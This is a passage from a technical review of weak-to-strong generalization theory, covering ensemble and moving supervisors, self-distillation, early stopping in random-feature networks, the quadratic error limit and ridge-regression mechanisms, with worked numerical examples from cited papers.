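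For linear students, Miyoshi and Okada show in *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning for Ensemble Teachers* that having more supervisors, and more varied ones, helps when the student's learning rate is below 1 and hurts when it is above 1. With three supervisors that have R = 0.7, independent errors and noise-free outputs, the student's final overlap is 0.82 at a learning rate of 0.3 and 0.58 at a rate of 1.4. With a single supervisor, it would be 0.70 at both rates. At a rate of exactly 1, each label overwrites what the student had learned along that input's direction, so no averaging takes place. Above 1, the student overshoots each label, and disagreement among the supervisors makes it swing back and forth.

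### Moving supervisors compared with frozen ones

Hirama and Hukushima (2008), in *On-line Learning of an Unlearnable True Teacher through Mobile Ensemble Teachers*, asked whether the movement or the number of supervisors matters more. They trained K perceptrons on the truth with the reversed band until the order parameters stopped changing. Then they either froze these supervisors or let them keep learning while the student trained. Continued learning changes the direction of the supervisors' errors but not their accuracy (their overlap with the truth stays at R ≈ 0.76), so the comparison isolates the effect of movement.

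The supervisors all learned from the same examples and ended up much alike, with q ≈ 0.91. The ceiling is therefore about 0.80. The cosine between their error directions is about 0.78, so even infinitely many of them are equivalent to only about 1.3 supervisors with independent errors. In a corresponding calculation, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel of nine language-model judges is equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Copies of one moving supervisor taken at widely separated times have learned from different examples and share far less error.

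For a student that follows the Hebb rule, the paper's equations give these results:

| Supervision | Final overlap | Final error | Lowest error during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One frozen supervisor | 0.76 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Infinitely many frozen supervisors | 0.80 | 30.1% | 30.1% |
| One or more moving supervisors | 1.00 | 38.3% | 28.6% |

With a single moving supervisor, the student reaches the true direction, which it cannot do with any number of these frozen supervisors. But a perceptron pointing in the true direction does poorly on this truth, so the student passes through the best possible error on its way and ends up worse than its supervisor. A student that follows the perceptron rule returns to the supervisors' own error with either kind of supervisor. If it learns slowly, it also reaches 28.6% for a while with one moving supervisor, which is lower than it ever reaches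 with infinitely many frozen ones.

Hirama and Hukushima had no procedure for stopping at the right moment. Weak labels cannot show how close the student is to the truth, so finding that moment seems to require at least some correct labels.

### Which errors the student inherits

The ceiling R/√q assumes that the student can reproduce all of its supervisors' errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, drop this assumption for linear students trained with squared loss. Such a student passes on only the errors it can represent, so only the overlaps between the errors that remain after training matter. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same mean squared error, 5, and their errors are spread over directions in the same proportions. The student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether the largest errors lie in a direction the student can represent.

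To choose or weight supervisors, a designer therefore needs to know more than how accurate they are and how often they agree. Disagreements show how the supervisors' errors differ, but not what error they all share. Li and Cai construct two supervisors and two possible truths that produce identical data when no correct labels are included. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 under one truth and the reverse under the other. Correct labels distinguish the two cases, and the number needed to choose the weights grows with the number of supervisors, not the size of the student.

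Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, learn how much weight to give each of several weak models while they train the strong one. Their method gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors, which they took as a sign that it identifies trustworthy ones. Li and Cai's theory suggests that accuracy is only a rough guide to a supervisor's value to the student. In their synthetic test, the rank correlation between the two was 0.70 when errors were equally strong in all directions, but 0.34 when they were not. Li and Cai did not test real language models.

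### How current practice differs

Most work on weak-to-strong generalization uses a single frozen supervisor. For example, in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a pretrained weak model with fixed weights labels every training input. Averaging over time cannot help here, so any gain must come from something else, such as a student with more capacity than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) lists several exceptions that update the labels in rounds or add supervisors, and *EnsemW2S* (2025) combines several weak language models token by token. The ensemble formula applies only loosely to these methods, but it gives a reason to prefer supervisors trained on different data.

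Moving supervisors are common in self-distillation, where a language model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, such as feedback on the student's answers. Miyoshi and Okada's supervisor moves because it learns from the truth, but this one takes its weights from the student, so the student's errors can enter the supervisor and come back as labels. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that training worked best when the supervisor was a moving average of the student's weights. Training was stable but less effective with a frozen supervisor, and unstable when the supervisor used the student's current weights.

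*When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared schedules for updating the supervisor of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on chemistry questions. After 100 training steps, accuracy was 70% with a frozen supervisor, 71% with a slow moving average, and 76% with a supervisor that copied the student every 50 steps. Copying every two steps gave 23%. In a 300-step run, the 50-step schedule failed completely at step 189. The researchers attribute the failure to a copy made while the student was drifting, which turned the drift into the new training target. In a model with an independent source of truth, the supervisor would have corrected such a drift.

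Temporary leads also occur with frozen supervisors, for a different reason. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to imitate larger ones on tasks with many steps. The student acts, and training moves its probabilities towards the larger model's in the same situation. On simulated household tasks, one student overtook its supervisor's 68.9% success rate, rising from 16.5% to 82.8% before falling to 73.7%. This is not weak-to-strong training, because the supervisor was the stronger model at the start.

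Zhong and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a small solvable model. A task requires two correct decisions, and the student makes them with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Training moves each one towards the supervisor's probability q_i:

dp_i/dt = λ_i p_i (1 − p_i)(q_i − p_i),

where λ_i sets how fast that decision changes. Let the supervisor make each decision correctly 83% of the time, which gives 68.9% success. The student starts at 99% on the first decision and 10% on the second. If the second changes much faster than the first, the student repairs its weakness before it loses its strength, and success climbs from 9.9% to 82% before it sinks back to 68.9%. Averaging plays no part here. The lead comes from something the student could already do better than its supervisor, and continued imitation destroys it.

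In the experiments, success peaked at different times on different kinds of task, so no single stopping point kept all the gains. On one kind, success peaked at 74% after 15 updates and ended at 28%, while on two others it peaked after 30 updates and held steady. Zhong and colleagues prevented most of the decline by switching off imitation, in successful attempts, for choices that the supervisor rated lower than the student did. This method requires a reliable signal of success, which a student with only weak labels does not have.

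## Random-matrix results: student capacity and early stopping

A student with one frozen supervisor has no changing or conflicting labels to average over. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a student can still outperform its supervisor by a wide margin, even without prior training, if it is much larger than the supervisor and stops training early enough. The supervisor's errors are systematic, and the student has the capacity to learn all of them. But most of them take far longer to learn than the true function, so the student can stop before it learns them.

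### Random-feature networks

A random-feature network has a single hidden layer of m units. Each unit multiplies the input x by its own random weight vector u_i and applies an activation function σ, such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's output is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_i w_i σ(u_i·x).

Training changes only the output weights w_i, while the vectors u_i keep their random starting values. The network is therefore linear in its trained weights, so deterministic equivalents apply to it. Its width m measures its strength, because a network with more units can represent more functions.

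Medvedev and colleagues train two such networks in sequence. The supervisor is narrow but has unlimited correct labels, so it finds the best fit its units allow, and its only source of error is its width. Training cannot improve it further, whereas Miyoshi and Okada's supervisor could have improved by learning more slowly.

The student has many more units than the supervisor, with random weights from the same distribution. Its output weights all start at zero, and it is trained only on the supervisor's outputs, for an unlimited number of inputs. Training uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with extremely small steps, and stops at a chosen time. Each network's error is its mean squared distance from the truth, scaled so that a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1. With correct labels, an infinitely wide student would eventually reach zero error, so the strong ceiling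 is zero error and PGR is 1 minus the ratio of the student's error to the supervisor's.

### What a narrow supervisor gets wrong

We can see what kind of error a narrow supervisor makes by treating functions as vectors. The squared length of a function is its average squared output, and the dot product of two functions is the average of their product. The true function has length 1, and the supervisor's output g has error L.

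The supervisor could make its output larger or smaller just by rescaling its weights. Since it is already the best fit, no rescaling can help, so the difference between g and the truth must be perpendicular to g. By Pythagoras, the squared length of g is then 1 − L. Its dot product with the truth is also 1 − L. The supervisor's output therefore contains the truth at a fraction 1 − L of its full strength, plus a perpendicular part with a squared length of (1 − L) − (1 − L)² = L(1 − L). The error splits accordingly:

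L = L² + L(1 − L).

With L = 0.1, the supervisor understates the truth by 10%, which contributes only 0.01 to its error. The other 0.09 comes from the part of its output perpendicular to the truth. Each random unit responds to many irrelevant features of the input as well as the relevant ones, and a narrow network has too few units for the irrelevant responses to cancel. A student that copied only the part along the truth would have a tenth of its supervisor's error.

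### Early stopping as a filter

The speed at which a wide student learns each part of its labels depends on the network's kernel. This is the average of σ(u·x)σ(u·x′) over random units, and it measures how similarly the network responds to two inputs x and x′. The kernel has eigenfunctions e_k with eigenvalues λ_k. The supervisor's output is a sum of these eigenfunctions, each with a coefficient g_k, and an infinitely wide student learns every coefficient independently of the others. After training time t, its output is

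student(t) = Σ_k (1 − e^(−λ_k t)) g_k e_k.

Each component starts at zero and gets most of the way to the supervisor's value by a time of about 1/λ_k, so components with larger eigenvalues get there sooner.

The effect is easiest to see in a linear network, where σ(z) = z. The components are then the input directions, and the eigenvalues are their variances. Suppose the input has 10,001 independent Gaussian components. The truth is the first component, which has variance 1. The other 10,000 are irrelevant and have variance 1/300 each. A supervisor with 292 random units has an error of about 0.1. The student learns the first component 300 times as fast as the others.

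| Training time | Share of the supervisor's true component learned | Share of its irrelevant components learned | Student's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63% | 0.3% | 0.186 |
| 3 | 95% | 1% | 0.021 |
| 10 | 100% | 3% | 0.010 |
| 100 | 100% | 28% | 0.017 |
| 300 | 100% | 63% | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 96% | 0.094 |
| unlimited | 100% | 100% | 0.100 |

At a training time of 10, PGR is 0.90. The exact stopping time matters little, because the error stays below 0.011 from about 5.5 to 30. If training continues indefinitely, the student reproduces its supervisor and loses the whole gain. Medvedev and colleagues observe the same rise and fall in simulations of linear and ReLU networks. They adopted early stopping from the language-model experiments of Burns and colleagues, and their model offers one explanation of why it might help there. Early stopping is essential here only because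 labels are unlimited. Zeinalpour and Najafi show that a fully trained student can also outperform its supervisor when labels are limited.

In this example, someone without any correct labels could find a good time to stop by plotting the student's squared distance from its training labels. The distance drops quickly from 0.9 to about 0.09 while the student learns the true component, then declines slowly as it learns the rest. The right time to stop is at the bend between these two phases. This works only because there are two learning speeds and the fast component contains the whole truth.

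The filter also works only if the truth lies in a direction that the student learns early. If the truth were one of the 10,000 low-variance components, the supervisor's error would be 0.97, and stopping early would only make the student worse. In the symmetric perceptron model, where a student could not improve on a frozen supervisor at all, the inputs had no preferred direction, so early stopping could not help.

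In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find the same kind of filtering under different conditions. Their models are also linear, but the supervisor learns from a limited number of noisy labels, and both models use each example only once, as in the online learning of the previous section. Part of the supervisor's error therefore comes from noise in its own training, spread over many low-variance directions. With n examples, a model learns the directions whose variance is above a threshold that falls roughly as 1/n, and its weights hardly change in the others. Limiting the number of examples thus has much the same effect as stopping early. Wu and colleagues prove upper bounds on the error, while the formula above gives its value.

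### The quadratic limit

The best result in the table is very close to L², or 0.01, which is the error that remains when the student removes the whole perpendicular part. The student cannot easily go lower, because it learns about the truth only through the supervisor's output, which contains the truth scaled by 0.9. As long as the student contains no more of the truth than its supervisor does, its error is at least L². Under that condition, the PGR is at most 0.9 for a supervisor with an error of 0.1 and at most 0.5 for one with an error of 0.5.

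A student can get slightly below L² if, in some components, the supervisor's output has the opposite sign to the truth. Filtering out those components brings the student's output closer to the truth than the supervisor's was. Medvedev and colleagues prove a limit that allows for this. Their proof needs only one property of the student, which is that shrinking its output towards zero would not bring it closer to its labels. Gradient flow from zero has this property at every stopping time, whatever features the student uses. Geometrically, the property places the student inside a ball whose diameter runs from the zero function to the supervisor's output. The ball has a radius of ½√(1 − L), and its centre is at a distance of ½√(1 + 3L) from the truth. The nearest point of the ball gives the limit:

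student's error ≥ ¼ [√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L)]² ≥ ¾ L².

For L = 0.1 this is 0.0092, a small correction. For L = 0.9 it is 0.65, so by this measure a supervisor only slightly better than nothing cannot produce a good student.

The limit applies well beyond the random-feature model. It holds for students with better features than their supervisor, including pretrained features, as long as the output weights start from zero. It also holds for other convex penalties and constraints that favour small outputs, such as a ridge penalty. A chain of students, each trained on the previous one's outputs, is also limited. The proven floor for a chain is lower, at [1 − √(1 − L)]², or 0.0026 for L = 0.1, but it is still of order L² and holds for any number of students.

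The quadratic limit does not directly constrain a student that starts from pretrained output weights rather than from zero. Such a student can contain more information about the true function than its supervisor's labels provide, and in the extreme case it is better than the supervisor before training begins. Fine-tuned language models start from pretrained weights, so this exception applies to them.

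The limit is also specific to squared error, whereas much of the interest in weak supervision is in classification. The student that reaches an error of L² outputs exactly 1 − L times the truth. Its overlap with the truth is therefore 1, and it always gets the sign right even though its output is too small. In the example above, the supervisor gives the wrong sign on 10.2% of inputs and the student, at a training time of 10, on 0.35%. If error is measured by sign, PGR is 0.97, above the 0.9 that the limit allows for squared error. The geometric argument doesn't limit the overlap, because the ball contains scaled-down copies of the truth. A supervisor that barely beats chance could therefore still produce an excellent classifier. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) cites a result by Wu and Sahai in which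 the supervisor's labels approach random guessing, yet under certain conditions the student generalizes perfectly.

### How close students come to the limit

Suppose the student's error is roughly the supervisor's error raised to some power. The quadratic limit caps this exponent at 2 when errors are small. Any exponent above 1 makes PGR approach 1 as the supervisor improves, so PGR alone does not measure how good the student becomes.

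For linear networks, Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student achieves an exponent of 2, up to logarithmic factors. The proof covers inputs with a few high-variance directions that contain the truth and many low-variance directions that don't. In their simulations, the fitted exponent is 2.03. They also prove a version in which the supervisor's error stays constant as the networks and the input dimension grow, and the example with 10,001 components follows this design. The theorem guarantees a student error of at most 100L², which is lower than the supervisor's error only if L is below 0.01. The actual error in the example is 1.01L², so the guarantee is weak more because of the proof method than because of the student.

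For ReLU networks, Medvedev and colleagues prove a weaker result, which assumes that the target is a linear function plus an even polynomial and that the inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere in d dimensions. Once a supervisor with m units is wide enough, the ratio of the student's error to the supervisor's is at most of order 1/√m, again up to logarithmic factors. For d above 200, they find that the supervisor's error falls no faster than about m^(−1.02). This bounds the student's error by roughly the supervisor's error raised to the power 1 + 0.5/1.02, or 1.49.

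They expected this to be an underestimate, and their simulations suggested that it was. With a linear truth, supervisors of 16 to 256 units and a student of 16,384 units, the fitted exponents were 1.55, 1.85 and 1.90 in 16, 32 and 64 dimensions. The student's limited width may explain the low value in 16 dimensions, since halving the width changed the results most when the dimension was low and the supervisor was good.

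### Bias and variance

Oliveira and Paquette replace the bound with a formula. They study the same two-stage training with an infinitely wide student, and derive deterministic equivalents for both networks' errors at any stopping time. Let b_k² be the share of the truth's squared length in component k, so that these shares add up to 1. The supervisor's width m enters through a single number ν, defined by

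Σ_k λ_k / (λ_k + ν) = m.

Each term in this sum is close to 1 if λ_k is much larger than ν and close to 0 if it is much smaller, so ν marks the edge of the supervisor's capacity: roughly m components have eigenvalues above it. The supervisor's error is

L = Σ_k b_k² ν / (λ_k + ν),

which is small if the truth lies in components with eigenvalues well above ν. In the linear example ν is 0.11, between the eigenvalue of the true component (1) and those of the irrelevant ones (1/300).

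The student's error is the sum of a bias and a variance:

bias(t) = Σ_k b_k² [(ν + λ_k e^(−λ_k t)) / (λ_k + ν)]²

variance(t) = C(t) · Σ_k b_k² ν λ_k / (λ_k + ν)².

Here the variance describes differences between students whose supervisors have different random units. The bias is the error that would remain if the outputs of many such students were averaged. C(t) is the share of the supervisor's scattered errors that the student has copied by time t:

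C(t) = [Σ_k λ_k (1 − e^(−λ_k t))² / (λ_k + ν)²] / [Σ_k λ_k / (λ_k + ν)²].

It rises from 0 to 1 during training, while the bias falls. If the truth lies in a single component, the bias falls towards L² and the variance rises towards L(1 − L). These are the same two parts as in the geometric argument. They add up to L at the end of training, when the student is a copy of its supervisor.

The formula also gives a simple proof of the quadratic limit. The bias is at least Σ_k b_k² [ν/(λ_k + ν)]², which is a weighted average of squares. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, and that average is L, so the student's error is at least L² for any activation function, truth and stopping time. This bound lacks the small correction in Medvedev and colleagues' limit because, averaged over random units, the supervisor shrinks each component of the truth but never reverses its sign.

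### ReLU networks reach an exponent of 2

For inputs on a sphere, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, which are polynomials sorted by degree. Degree 1 consists of linear functions, and degree 2 includes products of two different input components. There are about d^k harmonics of degree k, each with an eigenvalue of order d^(−k−1). Higher degrees contain many more functions, and the student learns them much more slowly. A ReLU network of this type has no odd degrees above 1, so it can never learn, for example, a function of degree 3.

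Oliveira and Paquette let the supervisor's width grow as a power of the dimension, m = d^α. Such a supervisor can represent harmonics of degree below α, because it has more units than there are such harmonics. If the truth is a single harmonic of degree k₀, the supervisor's error is of order d^(−(α − k₀)) when α is greater than k₀. When it is not, the error doesn't shrink at all. The student does best if it stops at about

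T = (ln m + ln(1/L)) / λ,

where λ is the eigenvalue of the truth's degree. Its error is then of order L² for every α above k₀. The same holds for other common activation functions, such as tanh and the logistic sigmoid, provided that the network can represent the truth's degree at all. Tanh, for instance, has only odd degrees.

These theorems are about the deterministic equivalent, and applying them to ReLU networks requires an extra assumption. The derivation treats the coordinates of the random features as Gaussian, but for ReLU units on a sphere they are not. Oliveira and Paquette assume Gaussian universality, meaning that this difference does not affect the errors in high dimensions. Earlier theorems prove similar results for networks that learn in a single stage, but not for this two-stage procedure. In simulations with 8, 16 and 28 dimensions, the errors closely follow the formula,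 so the assumption is plausible, though unproven.

| Network | Exponent | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear (Medvedev and colleagues) | 2 | Proof without universality |
| ReLU (Medvedev and colleagues) | at least 1.49 | Proof that uses universality; fixed dimension, growing supervisor |
| ReLU (Medvedev and colleagues) | 1.55 to 1.90 | Simulations in 16 to 64 dimensions |
| ReLU (Oliveira and Paquette) | 2 | Proof that uses universality; dimension and supervisor grow together |

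The two ReLU proofs cover different limits, so the later one does not simply replace the earlier one. When Oliveira and Paquette evaluate the earlier bound, by Medvedev and colleagues, in their limit, it gives an exponent of at most 5/3. It also guarantees an improvement only for supervisors with more than about d^(2k₀) units, whereas Oliveira and Paquette's formula predicts one as soon as the width grows faster than d^(k₀). For a truth of degree 2 in 100 dimensions, these thresholds are 100 million and 10,000 units, ignoring constants. But the earlier paper's general bound holds with high probability for networks of finite size, and Medvedev and colleagues assume universality only to convert it into an exponent.

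### Width and stopping time together

How much the student gains depends on the supervisor's width and the stopping time. For example, if the ground-truth function has degree 2 and the supervisor has d⁵ units, the supervisor's error is of order d^(−3).

| Highest degree the student has learned | Training time, ignoring logarithms | Student's error | Power of the supervisor's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
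| 1 | d² | order 1 | none, as the truth is still unlearned |
| 2 | d³ | d^(−6) | 2 |
| 4 | d⁵ | d^(−5) | 5/3 |
| 6 or more | d⁷ or more | d^(−3) | 1 |

A student that stops too early has learned almost nothing, and its error is far larger than its supervisor's. A student that stops somewhat late loses part of the gain. By the time it has learned degree 6, it has passed the edge of the supervisor's capacity, where most of the supervisor's errors lie, and has copied those errors.

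More generally, let γ be the highest degree the student has learned. The exponent is 2 while γ is between k₀ and the midpoint (α + k₀)/2. Beyond the midpoint it is (3α − k₀ − 2γ)/(α − k₀), which falls to 1 at γ = α. A wider supervisor therefore makes fewer errors and also leaves more room for error in the stopping time. If α is at or below k₀, the supervisor has not learned the truth, and neither network's error shrinks as the dimension grows, at any stopping time.

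### Truths with several components

A realistic truth probably has both simple and complicated parts, and there may be no stopping time that suits them all. Oliveira and Paquette add a small degree-4 part, whose share of the squared length is of order d^(−5), to the degree-2 truth. The supervisor again has d⁵ units and an error of order d^(−3), and it can represent both parts. Each part on its own would allow an exponent of 2.

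If the student stops after degree 2, it misses the small part, which leaves an error of order d^(−5). If it continues until it has learned degree 4, it also learns the supervisor's scattered degree-4 errors, which are of order d^(−5) too (see the table). No stopping time in between gives a smaller error, so the best exponent is 5/3 instead of 2. The student still improves greatly on its supervisor, as it does for every mixture whose degrees are all below α. If it stops after learning the highest degree k₀ in the mixture but before reaching α, its error is smaller than its supervisor's by a factor of at least d^(α − k₀), up to constants.

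The result is worse if part of the truth is beyond the supervisor's capacity. Suppose the supervisor has only d³ units, and the degree-4 part has a share of order 1/d. The supervisor learns the degree-2 part well and misses nearly all of the degree-4 part, so its error is of order 1/d, which approaches zero in high dimensions. But the student's error is also of order 1/d at every stopping time, so it can improve on its supervisor only by a constant factor. The student has enough capacity to learn the degree-4 part, but the supervisor's labels contain that part at only about 1/d of its true strength.

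## Random-matrix results: limited labels, regularization and features

A student trained to convergence can still outperform its supervisor if a regularization penalty, a small number of labels or the student's features make the supervisor's errors hard to copy. Theorists have solved all three cases for two-stage linear regression.

As before, the correct answers are x·B, where the input x has d components. The supervisor fits its weights V to n labels with noise of variance σ², and the student fits its weights W to m pseudo-labels x·V. A student with the same features, no regularization penalty and at least d pseudo-labels recovers V exactly, so its gain is zero. Any other student loses part of V, and it improves on its supervisor if the lost part contains more of the supervisor's error than of B.

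### Correcting too small a penalty

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses ridge regression at both stages. Inputs vary equally in all directions, and the true weight vector has length 1. The supervisor's best penalty is σ²d/n. With a smaller penalty, the supervisor fits too much of the noise in its labels, which makes V too long.

A student can correct this by shrinking V. With unlimited pseudo-labels and a ridge penalty λ, its weights are W = V/(1 + λ). Shrinking V slightly brings it closer to B only if V·V is larger than V·B, and the formulas of Moniri and Hassani imply that

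V·V − V·B = (σ²d/n − supervisor's penalty) × (a positive number).

The student can therefore win only if the supervisor's penalty was below the best value.

With 500 dimensions, 2,000 labels and a noise variance of 1, the supervisor has an error of 0.333 without a penalty and would have an error of 0.236 with its best penalty of 0.25. Without a penalty, its weight vector V is too long, since V·V is 1.33 while V·B is 1. A student with unlimited pseudo-labels and a penalty of 1/3 shrinks V by a quarter and reaches an error of 0.25. With 2,000 pseudo-labels, its best error is 0.263, and any penalty between 0 and 0.75 gives some improvement.

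The student gains only in squared error. As with the symmetric perceptrons, its overlap with the truth cannot exceed the supervisor's, which is 0.866 here, so it would be no better than the supervisor at predicting the sign of the answer.

With fewer pseudo-labels than dimensions, the student also loses part of the truth. Given 416 pseudo-labels in 500 dimensions, it can beat a supervisor without a penalty only if the supervisor's error is above 0.54, so the supervisor in the example is out of reach. (This value comes from solving the paper's error formula. The condition printed in the theorem has a sign and an inequality reversed.)

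### Too few labels to copy the supervisor

Zeinalpour and Najafi show that a shortage of labels can also help. In their first model, the supervisor and student use the same features and train without a penalty, and each has fewer labels than dimensions. Many weight vectors then fit the data perfectly, and each model learns the shortest one. The student therefore keeps only the part of V that lies in the m-dimensional space spanned by its inputs.

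If inputs vary equally in all directions, the student keeps the same average share, m/d, of the truth and the error. It then improves on the supervisor only if the supervisor is worse than a model that always outputs zero. This is why missing labels only do harm in the model of Moniri and Hassani. Zeinalpour and Najafi instead let the variance of the i-th direction fall as i^(−a), with a above 1, so the student keeps a larger share of V in high-variance directions. With a = 1.8, 400 dimensions and 50 pseudo-labels, it keeps about 99.8% of V in the first direction, half in the 31st and 1% in the last.

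The trade-off is easiest to follow when m is fixed and the dimension is very large. Let v be the part of the supervisor's error that comes from noise in its own training labels. This error is spread over so many directions that the student drops nearly all of it. But the dropped part still affects the pseudo-labels, where it looks like random noise, and a student that fits its labels exactly picks up a − 1 times its variance. The net saving is (2 − a)v. Against this, the student loses the truth in the directions it does not learn, which costs c·m^(−(a−1)) once m is large, with c = [(π/a)/sin(π/a)]^a. For a below 2 and little noise, the student therefore starts to win at about

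m = [c / ((2 − a)v)]^(1/(a−1)).

At a = 1.8, halving v raises this threshold by a factor of 2.4, so a supervisor with cleaner training labels is harder to improve on. For a between 2 and 2.5, fitting the dropped noise adds more error than dropping it removes. If the noise is low in this range, no fixed number of pseudo-labels gives a gain, however large the dimension.

The outcome changes if m is a fixed fraction of d. For a up to 2, the student outperforms the supervisor at every fraction below 1. For a between 2 and about 2.41, the largest value the proof covers, it does so only above a critical fraction. The table gives the theory's predictions for 400 dimensions and a supervisor with 200 labels, and the points where the student's advantage changes sign in simulations.

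| Decay a | Noise variance | Student wins with | Sign changes in simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 16 to 399 pseudo-labels | 17 |
| 1.8 | 2 | 1 to 399 | none |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 34 to 399 | 38 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1 to 3, and 29 to 399 | 3 and 29 |

In the last row, the supervisor is so noisy that even a student trained on one or two labels does better, because the student's outputs are close to zero. The gain disappears in every row as m approaches 400.

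### A student with more features than its supervisor

Zeinalpour and Najafi's second model uses the linear random-feature networks of Medvedev and colleagues. The true function again lies in a few high-variance directions, but this time the student has a limited number of pseudo-labels and trains to convergence.

Let s be the share of directions that contain the truth, and let t, w and ℓ be the supervisor's width, the student's width and the number of pseudo-labels, each divided by d. The supervisor's limited width enters through a number Λ, which equals s − t if t is below s and (1 − s)(t − s)/(1 − t) if t is above s. If either w or ℓ is below s, the student loses. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whether labels or units are scarcer:

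- with fewer labels than units (and ℓ below 1), the student wins if 2ℓ² − (w + 3s − Λ)ℓ + 2sw < 0, which limits ℓ to an interval;
- with fewer units than labels (and w below 1), it wins if w − s > Λ and ℓ > 2w(w − s)/(w − s − Λ), which sets only a minimum for ℓ.

Both regimes can occur for the same pair of models. Suppose there are 400 dimensions, 20 of which contain the truth, and the supervisor has 16 units and the student 320. According to the formulas, the student outperforms the supervisor with about 45 to 143 pseudo-labels, does worse with 144 to 648, and outperforms it again with 649 or more.

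At the lower end, the shortage of labels keeps the student from learning the supervisor's errors, as in the first model. Near 320 labels, the student has about as many labels as trained weights. It can only just fit the labels, and doing so takes very large weights, so its error rises sharply. With many more labels, the fit becomes stable, and the student's limited width filters out the supervisor's errors instead, because 320 random units cannot reproduce every rule in 400 dimensions. A student with at least 400 units and 400 labels would copy its supervisor exactly.

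Zeinalpour and Najafi call this an "active bottleneck". The scarcer of the two resources determines how much of the supervisor's error the student inherits, even if the other grows without limit. In this model, a gain also requires the student to have more units than its supervisor, which was unnecessary when both had the same features.

### Errors outside the student's features

Two pretrained models may represent the same input differently. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of identifying a car's brand. The student might use the logo, which takes few features, while the supervisor uses the car's overall design, which takes many, and either is enough for the task. The supervisor's mistakes then depend on the design and have almost nothing to do with the logo. Although these mistakes are systematic, they act like random label noise when the student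 trains on them, and they average out.

Suppose the supervisor's features span d_V directions, the student's span d_W, and the two have d_S directions in common. (Directions that coincide only partly count as fractions.) Both models can represent the truth almost perfectly, so nearly all error comes from noise in the supervisor's n labels. For Gaussian features and no penalty, the exact result is

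student's variance / supervisor's variance = [d_S + (d_W/m)(d_V − d_S)] / d_V.

The student inherits all of the supervisor's variance in the shared directions. The rest is multiplied by d_W/m, the usual rate at which random noise averages out when a model fits d_W weights to m labels. With 200 supervisor directions, 100 student directions and 10 shared ones, the student has 14.5% of its supervisor's variance at 1,000 pseudo-labels, 6% at 10,000 and 5% with unlimited labels. If 90 directions are shared, the figure cannot fall below 45%.

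Dong and colleagues confirm the formula in simulations with these dimensions. But the true function in these simulations is very weak, with a mean square of about 0.0003 against a noise variance of 0.01. They therefore test how noise passes from supervisor to student, and provide little evidence about how well the student learns a substantial rule. When the researchers lowered the noise variance to 0.0004, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

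They also tested real image models on estimating people's ages from 23,708 photographs. The student was always the same model, and the supervisors came from a different model family. PGR tended to be higher when a smaller share of the supervisor's directions overlapped with the student's. It also rose when they added noise to the supervisor's training labels, and fell when the supervisor had more labels to learn from. All three results fit the theory, in which the student gains by removing its supervisor's variance. The results do not cover a supervisor whose features cannot represent the task.

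Pretraining can also favour the truth directly. In the second mechanism of Moniri and Hassani, the student has already learned one relevant direction, and its ridge penalty hardly restricts the weights along that direction. A strong penalty then removes most of V elsewhere. In the 500-dimensional example, the student can now improve even on a supervisor with the best penalty, whose error is 0.236. With unlimited pseudo-labels, the student can reach an error of 0.222 if the favoured direction has an overlap of 0.68 with the truth, 0.168 if the overlap is 0.89, and 0.089 if it is 0.98. If the direction is exactly right, the error is 0.056, the square of the supervisor's, as in the quadratic limit for random-feature networks.

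In their third mechanism, the target function has an easy part and a hard part, each depending on one direction of the input. The easy part correlates with a linear function of the input, while the hard part does not. After one gradient step on its first layer, the supervisor has learned only the easy direction. A student that learned the hard direction in pretraining then takes one step on the supervisor's labels, after which its weights respond to both directions. Moniri and Hassani compare this to learning to converse in a new language, where a weak tutor can supply the vocabulary and the student brings its own reasoning skills. The theorem covers only this single step and does not calculate the student's error. Further training on the weak labels could make the student forget the hard direction.

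### Labels close to random guessing

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove the earlier result that a supervisor close to guessing on a yes/no task can produce a student whose accuracy approaches 100%. The student could represent the supervisor's rule exactly, and it fits every pseudo-label.

The supervisor learns from n correct labels, and the student from a larger number m of pseudo-labels. The student's features include a small group of high-variance directions, one of which determines the correct answer. The supervisor's features contain that direction too, but it stands out much less. In one case that satisfies the theorem's conditions, the student has about n³ features, and the important directions have n^1.5 times the variance of the others. The supervisor has about n² features, and its important directions have n^0.1 times the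 variance of the others. As a result, the supervisor's weights are spread over a very large number of irrelevant directions, with a tiny component along the correct one.

The student takes the shortest weight vector that fits its labels. This fit relies first on high-variance directions, because they need little weight to change the output. The student has far too few labels to learn the supervisor's weights in n² irrelevant directions. In this case, the student's accuracy stays close to chance if m is below about n^1.2 and approaches 100% if m is above that. In other cases, the student would fail if trained directly on the n correct labels but succeeds with the far more numerous pseudo-labels.

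The sharp jump depends on two idealizations. The first is that n goes to infinity. In simulations with n = 50, accuracy rises gradually. The second is that the true label direction coincides with a high-variance direction of the features. Wu and Sahai argue that this rarely happens in practice, and that when it doesn't, accuracy would move between two intermediate levels.

### When the student's error falls faster

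Machine-learning researchers often describe progress with a scaling law, in which error falls as a power of the amount of data. With enough data, a better exponent reduces error more than any constant factor does. Two papers seem to disagree about whether weak supervision can improve the exponent.

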